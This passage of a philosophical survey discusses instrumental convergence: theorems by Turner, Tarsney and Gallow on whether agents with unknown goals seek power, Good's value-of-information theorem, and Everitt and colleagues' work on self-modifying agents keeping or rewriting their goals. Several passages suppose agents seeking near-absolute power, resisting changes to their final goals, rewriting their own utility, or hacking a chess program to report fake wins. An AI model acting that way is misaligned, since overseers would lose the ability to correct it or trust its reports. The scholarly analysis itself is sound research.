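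Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later proved that agents need not be optimal, as long as their way of making decisions is "retargetable", which roughly means that changing a goal or some other setting can redirect it towards different outcomes. This covers agents that settle for a good enough option and agents that just choose better options more often. They also speculated that different rewards in training would give real systems different internal goals, so that most rewards would produce agents that seek power. Thorstad quotes this passage and replies that it goes well beyond what they proved. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* is an attempt at more general results than any of these theorems.

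The original paper included the caveats that its theorems apply to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Turner later came to think that he had been wrong to study optimal policies at all. His reason was that reward in training is closer to a signal that strengthens some of the system's ways of thinking and weakens others, and that the trained system does not adopt it as a goal. He still thought the theorems informative about agents that plan with a utility function of their own.

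This doubt therefore matters less here than in a forecast about present-day training, because a civilisation long after a singularity may well plan towards goals it really has, however it first acquired them.

### Civilisations that know what they want

Once we know a civilisation's goal, it no longer matters how many other goals it might have had. Suppose door A leads to a galaxy full of life, and door B to three arrangements of lifeless computers. The gardeners choose A, and would still choose it if B led to a hundred more arrangements. The theorems about regions are more useful here, because they start from a particular utility function. If we knew how much the gardeners cared about a dead planet and what its matter could do for living ones, we could often work out whether they would mine it.

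Keeping options open can still help a civilisation with a specific goal if it doesn't yet know how best to achieve it. Suppose the gardeners can't tell which of the four end states would support the most life, and expect each to score between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely. If they will find out the scores after going through a door but before choosing an end state, door B is worth 0.75 to them and door A only 0.5. Door B has no advantage if they will learn nothing before choosing, because every end state is then worth 0.5 to them.

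The extra 0.25 is therefore the value of being able to choose after learning more, and the gardeners have to weigh it against what they would lose in getting through door B. If they would lose 0.3, they should take door A. Once they know which end state is best, they gain nothing by keeping the others available, unless they might turn out to be wrong or their goals might change.

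## What can be predicted when an agent's goals are unknown

Philosophers have tried to work out how much we can predict about an agent whose goals are unknown, such as a civilisation discovered around another star. Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* needs fewer assumptions than the theorems about keeping options open. It assumes that the agent has some preferences about how things end up and plans rationally to satisfy them, but not that it collects rewards step by step or discounts later ones.

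### Lotteries within reach

Tarsney describes an agent's situation as a decision tree. The agent chooses at some branching points, chance decides at others with fixed probabilities, and every path ends in one of finitely many outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent does at each of its own branching points, and these choices may be random. Each strategy therefore assigns a probability to every outcome, and this assignment is called a lottery. An agent has more power if it can reach more lotteries.

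If a galaxy can end up full of gardens, hedonium or computers, every lottery over these outcomes can be drawn as a point in a triangle with one outcome at each corner. Each corner represents certainty of that outcome, and the centre represents equal chances of all three. The lotteries an agent can reach form a region of the triangle.

The agent maximises expected utility, but we don't know its utilities, so Tarsney treats them as random. He imposes three conditions on the probability distribution they come from:

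- **Symmetric:** swapping the utilities of different outcomes makes no difference to how probable they are. There is no advance reason to expect gardens to score higher than computers.
- **Regular:** no range of utilities has zero probability.
- **Almost surely non-uniform:** the probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero, because such an agent would in effect have no goals.

A "random agent" has utilities of this kind, maximises expected utility, and picks at random between equally good options. Tarsney calls a ranking of situations weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two situations as the lower-ranked one. The ranking is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. Each definition requires this to hold for every distribution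 that meets the three conditions.

### Four ways to have more power

Tarsney compares four senses in which situation A could give an agent more power than situation B.

| Relation | A gives more power than B if | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A's region contains all of B's and more | Strict |
| Interiority | B's region lies wholly inside A's, away from its edge | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds once some outcomes in B have swapped places | Weak only |
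| Permuted interiority | interiority holds once some outcomes in B have swapped places | Strict |

For inclusion, suppose a small fleet can produce gardens, hedonium or any gamble between them, while a large fleet can also produce computers. The large fleet can do everything the small one can, so no agent strictly prefers the small fleet. Tarsney uses a theorem from geometry to show that some agents strictly prefer the large one. A straight line can separate any lottery that only the large fleet can reach from the whole region the small fleet can reach. That line corresponds to a utility function that ranks the lottery above everything the small fleet offers. Slightly different utility functions also rank it higher, and regularity guarantees that these functions together have nonzero probability.

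In this example, if no two outcomes tie, computers are the best outcome with probability 1/3, and the agent then takes the large fleet. If another outcome is best, the agent is indifferent and tosses a coin. It therefore takes the large fleet with probability 1/3 + ½ × 2/3 = 2/3.

If the smaller region of lotteries lies in the interior of the larger one, every agent that prefers some outcome to another can do better with the larger region. For example, suppose the galaxy, left alone, has an equal chance of each outcome, and a fleet would let the agent move up to 10 percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. An agent that prefers one outcome to another gains by moving probability from the worse one to the better one. The general proof improves the best lottery in the smaller region in the same way. Because that lottery is not on the edge of the larger region, a small enough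 move produces a lottery that is still in the larger region.

Gallow finds it uninteresting that power is useful when getting it has no downside, since the same is true of birthday candles. Tarsney replies that his results also matter when there is a downside, because an agent that values a stronger position will accept some risk to reach it. For example, if gardens are worth 1 to an agent, hedonium 0.5 and computers 0, leaving the galaxy alone is worth 0.5 and having the fleet is worth 0.6. The agent should then try to get the fleet as long as the risk of ending up with computers is below one in six.

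Survival roughly fits the inclusion relation, because a destroyed agent is left with a single lottery over outcomes, which it could usually also have got by surviving and doing nothing. Money and energy fit interiority if they help with every possible end, though Tarsney admits this is an idealisation.

Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so neither region contains the other. The permuted relations can rank more of these choices because they ignore which outcomes an agent can bring about, but they also predict less. Suppose option A gives gardens, hedonium and computers probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while option B lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If gardens and hedonium swap places in A, its only lottery becomes one of B's two, so B gives more power by permuted inclusion. But an agent that prefers gardens to hedonium chooses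 A, and one that prefers hedonium chooses B. Both preferences are equally likely, so B is no more likely to be chosen than A.

With permuted interiority, agents again tend to choose the more powerful option, though with exceptions. Suppose one offer gives a fixed 60 per cent chance of gardens and 20 per cent each of hedonium and computers. A second offer swaps the chances of gardens and hedonium, but lets the agent reassign 5 percentage points as it likes. An agent that cares only about gardens takes the first offer. One that likes gardens and hedonium almost equally, and dislikes computers, takes the second because it can make computers less likely. Agents of this second kind make the more powerful offer the more common choice overall.

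### Ten possible futures

All four relations leave some pairs of situations unranked. Tarsney proves that no ranking can cover every pair and still be even weakly convergent.

Suppose there are ten equally likely futures. An agent can prevent one of them, which leaves the other nine with a probability of 1/9 each, or raise the probability of one to 3/12, which leaves the other nine with 1/12 each.

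An easily pleased agent gives nine of the futures a utility of 1 and the tenth a utility of 0. It prefers to strike out the bad future, which raises its expected utility to 1. If it boosts a good one instead, the bad one still has a probability of 1/12, so its expected utility is only 11/12. A hard-to-please agent gives one future a utility of 1 and the rest 0. It prefers to boost the good future, which gives it an expected utility of 3/12, compared with 1/9 for striking out a bad one.

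More generally, if m is the average utility of the ten futures, then

striking out the worst is worth m + (m − worst)/9,

boosting the best is worth m + (best − m)/6.

Striking out is therefore better only if the worst future is more than 1.5 times as far below the average as the best future is above it.

Symmetry doesn't settle whether we face an easily pleased agent or a hard-to-please one, since the first kind's one bad future, or the second kind's one good future, could equally well be any of the ten. Regularity forbids a distribution that contains only one of these kinds, but it allows one in which nearly all agents are very close to the easily pleased kind, and another in which nearly all are close to the hard-to-please kind. Any complete ranking must put one option at least as high as the other, so it will be wrong for one of these distributions.

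Numerical measures of power fail for the same reason. Tarsney considers one that averages the highest probability the agent could give to each possible set of outcomes. For the ten futures, boosting scores about 0.58 and striking out about 0.56, so the measure would wrongly predict that easily pleased agents prefer boosting.

Economists face a similar problem when they rank menus by how much flexibility they offer. One menu clearly offers at least as much as another if it contains all the other's options, but in many pairs neither menu contains the other. According to *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (2023), the complete ranking whose choices come closest to those of a pure wish for flexibility is the one that counts options, though the paper doesn't argue for counting in practice. Counting has the weakness that adding an option that hardly differs from an existing one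 counts as more freedom. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) describes this weakness, which Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu, who gave counting an axiomatic basis in 1990, recognised themselves. The same problem arises with Dreamland's many kinds of sheep-counting.

### Absolute power and a world of rivals

Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that has it can reach every lottery, so its region contains all others, and no expected-utility maximiser would prefer another situation. This is true of both the easily pleased agent and the hard-to-please agent, although they differ over vetoes and pushes. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, because small changes in what an agent can reach change its expected utility only slightly.

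How much an agent would risk for absolute power still depends on its goals. Suppose a failed attempt would leave it with its worst outcome. The hard-to-please agent can get only 0.25 by boosting, so it should accept any risk below 75 per cent. The easily pleased agent can get 1 by striking out the future it dreads, so it should accept no risk. Tarsney makes the same exception for agents whose prospects are very good without power.

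In a world of many strong rivals, nobody has a realistic chance of near-absolute power. Gaining influence makes some outcomes possible but rules out others, such as a quiet private life, and it may provoke retaliation. The choices are then like the one between a veto and a push, so predicting what an agent will do requires knowing something about its goals. Tarsney's results are therefore most informative about a civilisation that could become a singleton. For one that already is a singleton, they mainly predict that it will avoid losing its position, and predict almost nothing about how it will use that position.

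An agent can also gain power without taking any from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but if any one of them asked for different toppings, the rest would defer. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer. The gardeners and the theorem-provers could both gain from a better telescope, but they could not both have the final say over the same planet. Tarsney leaves open exactly when an agent that seeks power would also try to disempower others.

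### When the act itself matters

An agent might care how it reaches an outcome as well as what the outcome is. Tarsney mentions agents that dislike seeking power in itself. He suspects they make little difference to weak and strict convergence, because an unknown agent is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it. Gallow, by contrast, builds preferences about acts into his model.

In Gallow's model, a "world" is a complete way things could turn out, as far as the agent can tell, and a number measures how well each world satisfies the agent's desires. Two different acts can lead to the same world in a small-world decision, but not in a grand-world decision, where each world includes the agent's choice. Suppose an agent can bring about any world for certain, or choose an act that leaves the result to chance. In a small-world decision, no desires make the uncertain act better than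 all the certain ones, but in a grand-world decision, an agent that enjoys surprises might prefer it. Gallow thinks that real agents face grand-world decisions. For example, an agent that loves calculating digits of pi might not want to stop to turn humanity's atoms into something else.

He also treats the agent's desires as random, under three conditions. We expect every world to satisfy the agent equally well, a world is as likely to fall short of that expectation by a given amount as to exceed it by the same amount, and learning how much the agent values one world gives us no information about how much it values another.

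Under these conditions, an agent is equally likely to prefer either of two one-off acts with different expected consequences. Each possible set of desires has an equally probable mirror image, in which worlds above the expected value move the same distance below it, and vice versa. This reverses the agent's preference between the two acts. The result holds however the acts differ, so the odds are still even if one of them involves building a fortress or improving the agent's mind.

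With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be best overall, even if each act has an even chance of beating any other single act. If the values of worlds follow a normal distribution, acts that leave less to chance are more likely to be best. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by taking the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities that the act gives to each world. An act with one certain result scores 1, while an act with four equally likely results scores √(4 × 1/16) = ½.

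An act's expected utility is a weighted average over its possible results, so when there are several, the good and bad ones partly cancel out. An act with only one possible result has no averaging, so it is more likely to be either the best or the worst option. If one act has a single possible result and two others have four equally likely results each, the first act is best about 40 per cent of the time, and each of the others about 30 per cent.

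Gallow doubts that this bias favours most of Bostrom's convergent goals. An agent may not be able to foresee what it will do with a better mind, and keeping a highly disruptive agent alive could make the future less predictable. The bias also doesn't make any particular act likely. In Gallow's example, people asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but are very unlikely to pick either.

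In a grand-world decision with n acts, each act also has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being the best. This is because it is better than each of the other n − 1 acts with probability ½, and being better than some of them makes it more likely to be better than the rest. The minimum is 25 per cent for three acts and 12.5 per cent for four, but less than 0.1 per cent for eleven, so it rules out very little when there are many acts.

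### More choices later on

The argument from mirror images fails when the agent will choose again later, because the agent can then pick the best of several worlds and ignore the worst. In the mirror image, where its preferences are reversed, the world it would have picked becomes the worst one, and it picks another.

Gallow describes a game that offers a new prize each day. The agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are five prizes, each equally likely to be the best, the agent waits on the first day with probability 4/5. This holds both for a "resolute" agent, which chooses a whole plan at the start and sticks to it, and for a "sophisticated" one, which first predicts how it will choose later. Turner and colleagues found the same kind of preference for keeping options open.

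The option that leaves an agent with more choices can also be the more dangerous one. Suppose an agent can either stay alive for certain, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. With up to five rounds, there are six possible plans, and five of them begin with pulling the trigger. Gallow concludes that, all else equal, a resolute agent, which chooses a plan and sticks to it, is much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

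The bias towards roulette depends on treating survival after two rounds as a different outcome from survival after three. It disappears if the agent cares only about whether it ends up alive or dead, because half of all random desires then favour life and lead it to take the safe option, while the other half favour death and lead it to play.

Readers of Gallow's 2023 draft criticised both the even-odds result and the independence of desires. One argued that we can infer little about the first step from even odds between any two complete plans, because nearly all the best plans could begin by improving technology. The reader imagined an agent that makes a million changes to the world and can first develop technology that makes each later change ten times as large. Gallow answered that more plans may begin with better technology, but those plans may also leave more to chance, and he didn't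 know which of these opposing biases would be stronger.

The reader then removed both biases by making everything predictable and keeping the number of available actions the same. Under Gallow's conditions, the agent would have no reason to favour technology, since as many plans begin with it as without it and the values of the resulting worlds are independent of each other. Another reader objected to this independence, because agents should value similar worlds similarly. If they do, a million tiny changes lead to worlds that are all worth about the same, while larger changes give the agent a more varied range to choose from, so technology would be useful to most random agents.

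### Why Tarsney and Gallow disagree about power

The philosophers Tarsney and Gallow both find some truth in instrumental convergence. Tarsney thinks it applies to seeking power, while Gallow thinks it applies only to leaving less to chance, having more choices later and, in many decisions, keeping one's present desires. Their mathematics is compatible, and they disagree mostly because they count different things as outcomes.

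In Tarsney's model, different routes can lead to the same outcome, so a large fleet can do everything a small fleet can. But in a grand-world decision, identical gardens count as different outcomes if different fleets planted them. Neither fleet can reach any of the other's lotteries, so neither inclusion nor interiority holds between them. Only the permuted relations can still rank the fleets, and we can predict less from them.

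Gallow and Tarsney also mean different things by random desires. Gallow's conditions require values well above the average to be as likely as values equally far below it, which rules out populations made up almost entirely of easily pleased agents or almost entirely of hard-to-please ones. Under his conditions, the best and worst of the ten futures tend to be equally far from the average, and boosting is more likely to be the better choice. His stronger assumptions therefore give a prediction where Tarsney's give none, but that prediction can more easily be wrong about real agents.

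Grand-world decisions seem the right model for an agent that cares about its own conduct, but Gallow's independence condition is a stronger assumption. Under it, the same gardens planted by two different fleets are no more alike in value than gardens and computers. An agent could have such desires, but it is hard to see why most would. The theorem-provers may slightly prefer one way of reaching a second star, but they care far more about what they can prove there over the next million years. Tarsney's model seems more accurate for civilisations like theirs. Gallow's better fits a civilisation that wants never to have robbed anyone, because such a civilisation cannot regard a stolen star and a purchased one as the same outcome.

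Thorstad takes Gallow's work to show that we need substantive assumptions about what agents want before we can conclude that they would seek power in a dangerous way. Tarsney's incompleteness result supports this for most choices. The main exception is near-absolute power, but to predict what an agent would risk for such power, we still need to know how content the agent would be without it.

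## Whether knowledge is sought by nearly every agent

Knowledge is useful to any agent that isn't sure how to achieve its goals, whatever those goals are. I. J. Good proved a theorem to this effect in 1967. If an agent maximises expected utility, making a free observation before it chooses never lowers its expected utility.

### Good's theorem

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Suppose you want to bet on a horse called Eclipse. You could work out its probability of winning using only the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or using everything you know about the race. Each probability is correct relative to its own evidence, so the puzzle is why you should prefer the second. Good answered that choices based on more evidence have at least as high an expected utility as those based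 on less. Frank Ramsey had proved a version of this in a note from the 1920s that he never published, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a similar argument in 1931.

Suppose a civilisation can back one of two projects. Exactly one will work and yield 100, and the other will yield nothing. The probability of working is 0.6 for project A and 0.4 for project B. If the civilisation acts now, it backs A, which has an expected value of 60. It could instead wait for a free signal that indicates the right project 80 per cent of the time. The table splits each project's expected value according to which project the signal indicates.

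| | Signal names A | Signal names B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back A | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Back B | 8 | 32 | 40 |

The 48, for example, is 0.6 × 0.8 × 100. Without the signal, the civilisation has to choose a whole row, and the better row is worth 60. With the signal, it can choose the better entry in each column, which gives 48 + 32 = 80, so the signal is worth 20.

Good's proof is the same comparison for any number of acts, hypotheses and results. Let uᵢⱼ be the utility of act j if hypothesis Hᵢ is true. The table's entry for act j and result Eₖ is then

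f(j, k) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) × P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) × uᵢⱼ.

Choosing now is worth maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k), the total of the best row. Learning first is worth Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k), the sum of each column's best entry. A column's best entry is at least as large as its entry in any one row, so learning first is never worth less than choosing now, and it is worth more unless a single act is best whatever the result.

If a signal is right only 55 per cent of the time, the entries for backing A become 33 and 27, and those for backing B become 18 and 22. Backing A is better in both columns, so the civilisation still expects 60 and has no reason to want the signal. In this example, a signal on its own must be right more than 60 per cent of the time to raise the expected payoff. But signals that are useless individually can be useful together. Three independent signals of the 55 per cent kind raise the expected payoff from 60 to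 about 61.2, because B becomes the better bet if all three point to it. A long-lived agent might therefore collect many facts that would never change a decision individually.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* connects the theorem with power by noting that an agent that has learned something can still act as if it had not, so it can reach every lottery over outcomes that it could reach before. Without a signal, the civilisation can give itself any chance of winning between 40 and 60 per cent, by backing B, backing A or choosing between them at random. With the 80 per cent signal, the range runs from 20 per cent, if it always goes against the signal, to 80 per cent, if it always follows the signal. The 55 per cent signal leaves the range unchanged. Tarsney applies the same reasoning to cognitive improvements that let an agent learn more from the evidence it already has, but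 he admits that information is almost never literally free.

### When it is better not to know

The 80 per cent signal is worth up to 20 to the civilisation, but less if it has to wait. If the prize shrinks by 1 per cent for each year of delay, the signal has to arrive within 28 years to be worth waiting for. After 29 years, the expected payoff would be 80 × 0.99²⁹, which is just under the 60 expected without the signal. At that rate, the civilisation would have no use for advice from anyone more than 14 light years away, because a question and its answer would take more than 28 years.

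Even free information can do harm. In an example from *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, you are choosing between a crime novel and a biography, and would enjoy the novel more because of the suspense. If you find out who the villain is before choosing, you will prefer the biography, but enjoy it less than you would have enjoyed the unspoiled novel. The philosopher Wheeler replies that learning has a hidden drawback in every apparent exception to Good's theorem. If so, the theorem holds, but we could use it to predict an agent's behaviour only if we knew which kinds of knowledge had such drawbacks for that agent.

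The theorem also assumes that agents assign definite probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as one who believes only that the chance of success is between 40 and 60 per cent.

Other agents can make knowledge dangerous. A list of a civilisation's weak points helps it to repair them, but also helps anyone who steals the list. Even the ability to receive information can be a liability. Nobody has a reason to threaten a civilisation that can't receive the threat, but once it builds a receiver, others may gain by threatening it. Good's proof does not cover such cases, because it assumes that making an observation leaves the rest of the situation unchanged. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates this assumption with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that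 it is.

Predictors cause stranger problems. In Gallow's Pay for Ignorance, a predictor that is never wrong has studied the program of an agent that wants only paperclips. The agent will soon have the chance to give away one paperclip. If the predictor foresaw that the agent would do so, it has already awarded the agent 100. The predictor will reveal its prediction before the agent decides, unless the agent gives up 90 paperclips not to hear it.

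Gallow supposes that the agent chooses whichever act it would be most glad to learn it had chosen. If it hasn't heard the prediction, it gives the paperclip away, because learning that it had done so would be good news: it would mean that the 100 had been awarded. If it has heard the prediction, giving the paperclip away brings no further news and loses it one paperclip, so it refuses. The predictor foresees these choices, so the agent ends up with nothing if it listens, and with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9 paperclips if it gives up 90 to avoid hearing the prediction. An agent that takes its own later choices into account will therefore give up the 90.

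An agent that can stick to a plan does much better. It hears the prediction, gives away the paperclip anyway, and ends up with 99.

This way of choosing is called evidential decision theory, and Skyrms points out that Good's theorem fails for agents that follow it. The theorem can also fail for agents that consider only what their acts would cause. In another case from *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a psychologist has put a dollar in whichever of two boxes you would take if you had no evidence about them. Someone offers you a note that is 90 per cent likely to name the box with the dollar. You can expect to get the dollar if you don't read the note, but only 90 cents on average if you do, because you will follow it.

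The argument that information never shrinks an agent's options assumes that the agent can ignore what it has learned. The reader of the note can't, and neither can someone who knows how the crime novel ends. Software minds could be especially easy to predict, since a rival might run a copy of them. But they might also be especially good at committing to a plan. If so, they would have no reason to pay to avoid information in Gallow's example.

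### When science is nearly complete

Under Good's theorem, knowledge is valuable only if it might change a choice. A civilisation that has been doing science for a million years might have few discoveries left that could change its choices.

A civilisation is more likely to run out of general laws to discover than of other kinds of knowledge. If the basic laws of physics are few, it could find them all. If its theory already predicts every experiment it can perform, another experiment is unlikely to change what it does. But it might never be certain that it had found every law. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes idealised learning agents, notes that in the most general environments there are always hypotheses an agent can't rule out, because they predict the same observations for the actions the agent actually takes.

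Even a tiny chance of a useful discovery could justify a lot of research. Suppose the theorem-provers own 100 billion stars and think there is a one-in-a-million chance that further physics would double the number of theorems they get from each star. They should be willing to devote up to about a millionth of their output to the search, which is the output of 100,000 stars. Each failed search would lower the odds of success and therefore the amount worth devoting to further searches.

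Local facts would remain to be learned even if physics were complete, because the same laws allow a planet to have an ocean or not. These facts also go out of date, so the gardeners would have to keep checking which species were declining and whether the climate was changing. A civilisation that only maintained hedonium would need to know much less, perhaps little more than whether the hedonium was working and whether anything was about to hit it.

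A civilisation could never run out of mathematics to discover. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can settle every arithmetical question. There are also infinitely many provable theorems. However, most of them would never change what a civilisation does, unlike a faster algorithm or the discovery that a cipher is unsafe.

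Skyrms shows that Good's theorem holds even for an agent that learns only by thinking, as a mathematician may, if the agent trusts its future conclusions in a particular way. For example, on the supposition that it will end up 90 per cent confident in a conjecture, the agent must already be 90 per cent confident in it now.

Knowledge of rivals may go out of date especially quickly, because rivals can change their plans when they notice that someone is watching. It also arrives late, since a civilisation 1,000 light years away may have changed completely in the 1,000 years its light takes to reach us. Two rivals that keep improving might never finish studying each other, whereas a singleton with no neighbours would only have to keep track of its own members.

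### Knowledge as a final goal

An agent that wants knowledge for its own sake has no reason to stop learning when knowledge is no longer useful. The computer scientist Laurent Orseau designed idealised agents whose only goal is to learn about their environment. They need no external reward because they can measure their progress by how much their uncertainty has fallen.

Such an agent starts with a set of hypotheses about its environment and gives each a probability p. Its uncertainty is the entropy of these probabilities,

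H = −Σ p log₂ p,

measured in bits. This is 0 if the agent is certain and 1 if it has two equally likely hypotheses. The information gain from an observation is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it. The agent acts to maximise the total gain it can expect up to some final time. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out, it never has to balance exploring against using what it knows, because exploring is all it wants to do.

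This agent would value both signals about the two projects, even the 55 per cent signal, which was useless to the civilisation that wanted the 100. Its uncertainty before either signal is 0.97 bits. On average, the 80 per cent signal removes 0.27 bits and the 55 per cent signal removes only about 0.007 bits.

Another version of the agent looks for observations it finds hard to predict. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that this version works badly in environments that involve chance, because noise distracts it. It could watch someone toss a fair coin for ever, since each toss is unpredictable. The version that maximises information gain has no reason to keep watching once it knows the coin is fair, because further tosses give it no new information.

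Wanting knowledge may also protect an agent from deceiving itself. Mark Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its own observations. According to *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), they argued, without complete proofs, that agents seeking reward, a fixed goal or correct predictions would all use the box, but that knowledge-seekers would not use it consistently. A likely reason is that an agent learns little about the world from observations it has made up.

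Even the desire for knowledge may be satiable. Entropy can't fall below zero, so an agent can't expect to gain more information in total than the entropy its beliefs started with. An agent with two equally likely hypotheses can expect to gain at most one bit, however long it lives. The total can be infinite if there are infinitely many hypotheses.

The goal of seeking knowledge would not satisfy the theorem-provers. An idealised knowledge-seeker already knows everything that follows logically from its beliefs, so a new proof would give it no information. The goal would not satisfy the gardeners either. A knowledge-seeker might protect a living planet while it still had something to learn from it, but would have no reason to do so afterwards.

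### Dick's intelligence principle

Orseau's agents seek knowledge because he defined them that way. The historian of science Steven Dick argued that real civilisations would also come to be driven by the search for knowledge. According to his "Intelligence Principle" (Dick 2003, *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*), the effort to improve and pass on knowledge and intelligence is the main force behind cultural evolution, and societies will raise their intelligence as far as they can.

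Dick estimates that the oldest civilisations could be 7.5 billion years old, if intelligence took five billion years to evolve after the oldest Sun-like stars formed about 12.5 billion years ago. Cultures change much faster than bodies, and the human brain has not changed in size or structure for about 100,000 years. Better knowledge gives individuals and societies an advantage, just as greater intelligence helped *Homo sapiens* outcompete other hominids. Dick therefore expects societies to build artificial minds once they can. He thinks most intelligence in the universe is probably artificial if technological civilisations typically last more than 1,000 years.

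He expects these minds to study younger cultures constantly, because each may have taken a unique path in science, technology and mathematics. A civilisation that has completed its physics could plausibly still be interested in this, since it could not work out another culture's history from physical laws alone.

Dick's evidence comes from one planet, but a law of cultural evolution would have to hold for civilisations in general. He acknowledges that there is no widely accepted theory of cultural evolution and he is mostly extrapolating from current trends. He first calls the improvement of intelligence "the central driving force", but in his conclusion he calls it "a central driving force".

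The principle is also hard to test. Dick writes that any society able to increase its intelligence would do so, "or fail to do so at its own peril". The collapse of a society that had stopped learning would support the principle, but if such a society flourished, Dick could reply that the danger had not yet arrived.

Dick's argument from advantage is strongest where societies compete, because those that learn faster may displace the others, whether or not anyone values knowledge for its own sake. A secure singleton faces much less of this pressure. The happiness-maximisers, for example, might dismantle most of their intellect once they had perfected hedonium and were safe, but his principle predicts that they would keep improving it.

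Competitive advantage is also a reason to want knowledge as a means, not for its own sake. Dick leaves open what artificial minds would use their knowledge for, and regards this as a question of values. His principle is therefore better understood as a tendency among societies that have rivals and still have useful things to learn. Human societies have always been in that position, so we can't tell from human history whether the tendency would continue without rivals or after the useful discoveries had run out.

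## Whether an agent would keep its final goals

A civilisation that keeps learning will keep changing its plans. If its members are software, or can edit their own brains, it could also change its final goals. The usual argument that it would keep them is that an agent has to judge a proposed change of goal by some standard, and the standard it has is its present goal.

The standard example is a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. He would refuse it because he doesn't want anyone killed and can foresee that taking it would lead him to kill. Promising him that he would feel no regret would not change his mind, since he objects to the deaths. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a similar case, in which a machine that wants only paperclips starts to wonder whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal.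 The machine would judge each goal by how many paperclips would result from adopting it, and by that measure the goal it already has is usually best.

The argument covers only final goals. Bostrom expects intelligent agents to change their instrumental goals routinely as they learn. The theorem-provers, for example, would give up on a star they had planned to use if they learned it was about to explode. Humans often seem happy to let even their final goals drift, but Bostrom suggests that this may be because they don't know exactly what those goals are. In that case, some people who seem to change their final goals would really be changing their beliefs about what those goals are.

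Many agents have several final goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that survival can help with one of an agent's goals without helping with its goals as a whole, and something similar is true of keeping goals. Suppose a civilisation wants both theorems and gardens. It should keep both goals if it judges by both together, although judging by theorems alone would favour deleting its desire for gardens and replacing them with computers. The argument therefore protects the whole set of goals, provided that the agent uses the whole set to judge any change.

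### Agents that can rewrite themselves

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalises the argument. At each step, the paper's agent acts on the world and chooses the utility function it will have at the next step, with no limit on which function it can choose. A real agent would have less freedom than this, but an agent that keeps its goals when it is completely free to change them should also keep them when it is less free.

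Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and γ is again the discount factor. Let u₀ be the agent's present utility function, uₖ the function it will have k steps from now, and hₖ everything that has happened by then. The agent could score a possible future by its present function,

u₀(h₁) + γu₀(h₂) + γ²u₀(h₃) + …,

or by whatever function it will have at the time,

u₁(h₁) + γu₂(h₂) + γ²u₃(h₃) + ….

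Everitt and colleagues call an agent that uses the second sum "hedonistic", because it wants to be satisfied with each situation when it gets there. An agent that uses the first sum is "realistic" if it takes into account that a new utility function would change how it acts, and "ignorant" if it assumes that it will carry on as planned however it modifies itself.

Suppose the theorem-provers achieve a utility of 0.6 at every step, and γ is 0.9. If they installed a function that gives every situation a 1, they would have no reason to prove anything, and their output would fall to a level their old function scores at 0.1. Since 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10, the totals are as follows.

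| Type of agent | Score for keeping the goal | Score for installing the new function | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Rewrites itself |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps its goal |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each row in the table. A hedonistic agent can do no better than install a utility function that always gives 1. An ignorant agent sees no difference between modifying itself and not, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that plans optimally will only turn into agents that also act optimally by its original utility function.

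The last proof starts with an agent considering a successor that would act badly, by the original function, after some possible observation. Every observation has some chance of occurring, so a successor that always acted well would have a higher expected score, and an optimal agent therefore rejects the bad one. The successor it does choose acts optimally by the original function, so the same reasoning applies to that successor's own choice and to every later one. Hibbard had proved in 2012 that at least one optimal plan leaves the agent unmodified. This guarantee is weaker because it also holds for ignorant agents, which have other optimal plans that wreck them.

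In the paper's main example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it type a command setting its own utility to 1 forever. A hedonistic agent types the command, but a realistic one keeps playing chess because it sees that the command would make it stop trying to win. However, the theorem does not rule out a realistic agent hacking the chess program to report wins that never happened, because that changes what the agent observes, not its utility function.

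The word "hedonistic" is a little misleading here, because happiness-maximisers who fill galaxies with hedonium could be realistic agents. If they judge by their present goal, they would regard adopting a utility function that gave the maximum score to an empty galaxy as a disaster, since nobody would then build any hedonium.

Everitt and colleagues admit that it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well as measured by their original utility function. The theorems are more useful for showing that, to preserve its goals, an agent must foresee how a modification would change its behaviour and judge the result by its present utility function. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows exactly what each modification does. A real redesign might change a goal unnoticed, so a realistic agent would try to keep its goals but might fail.

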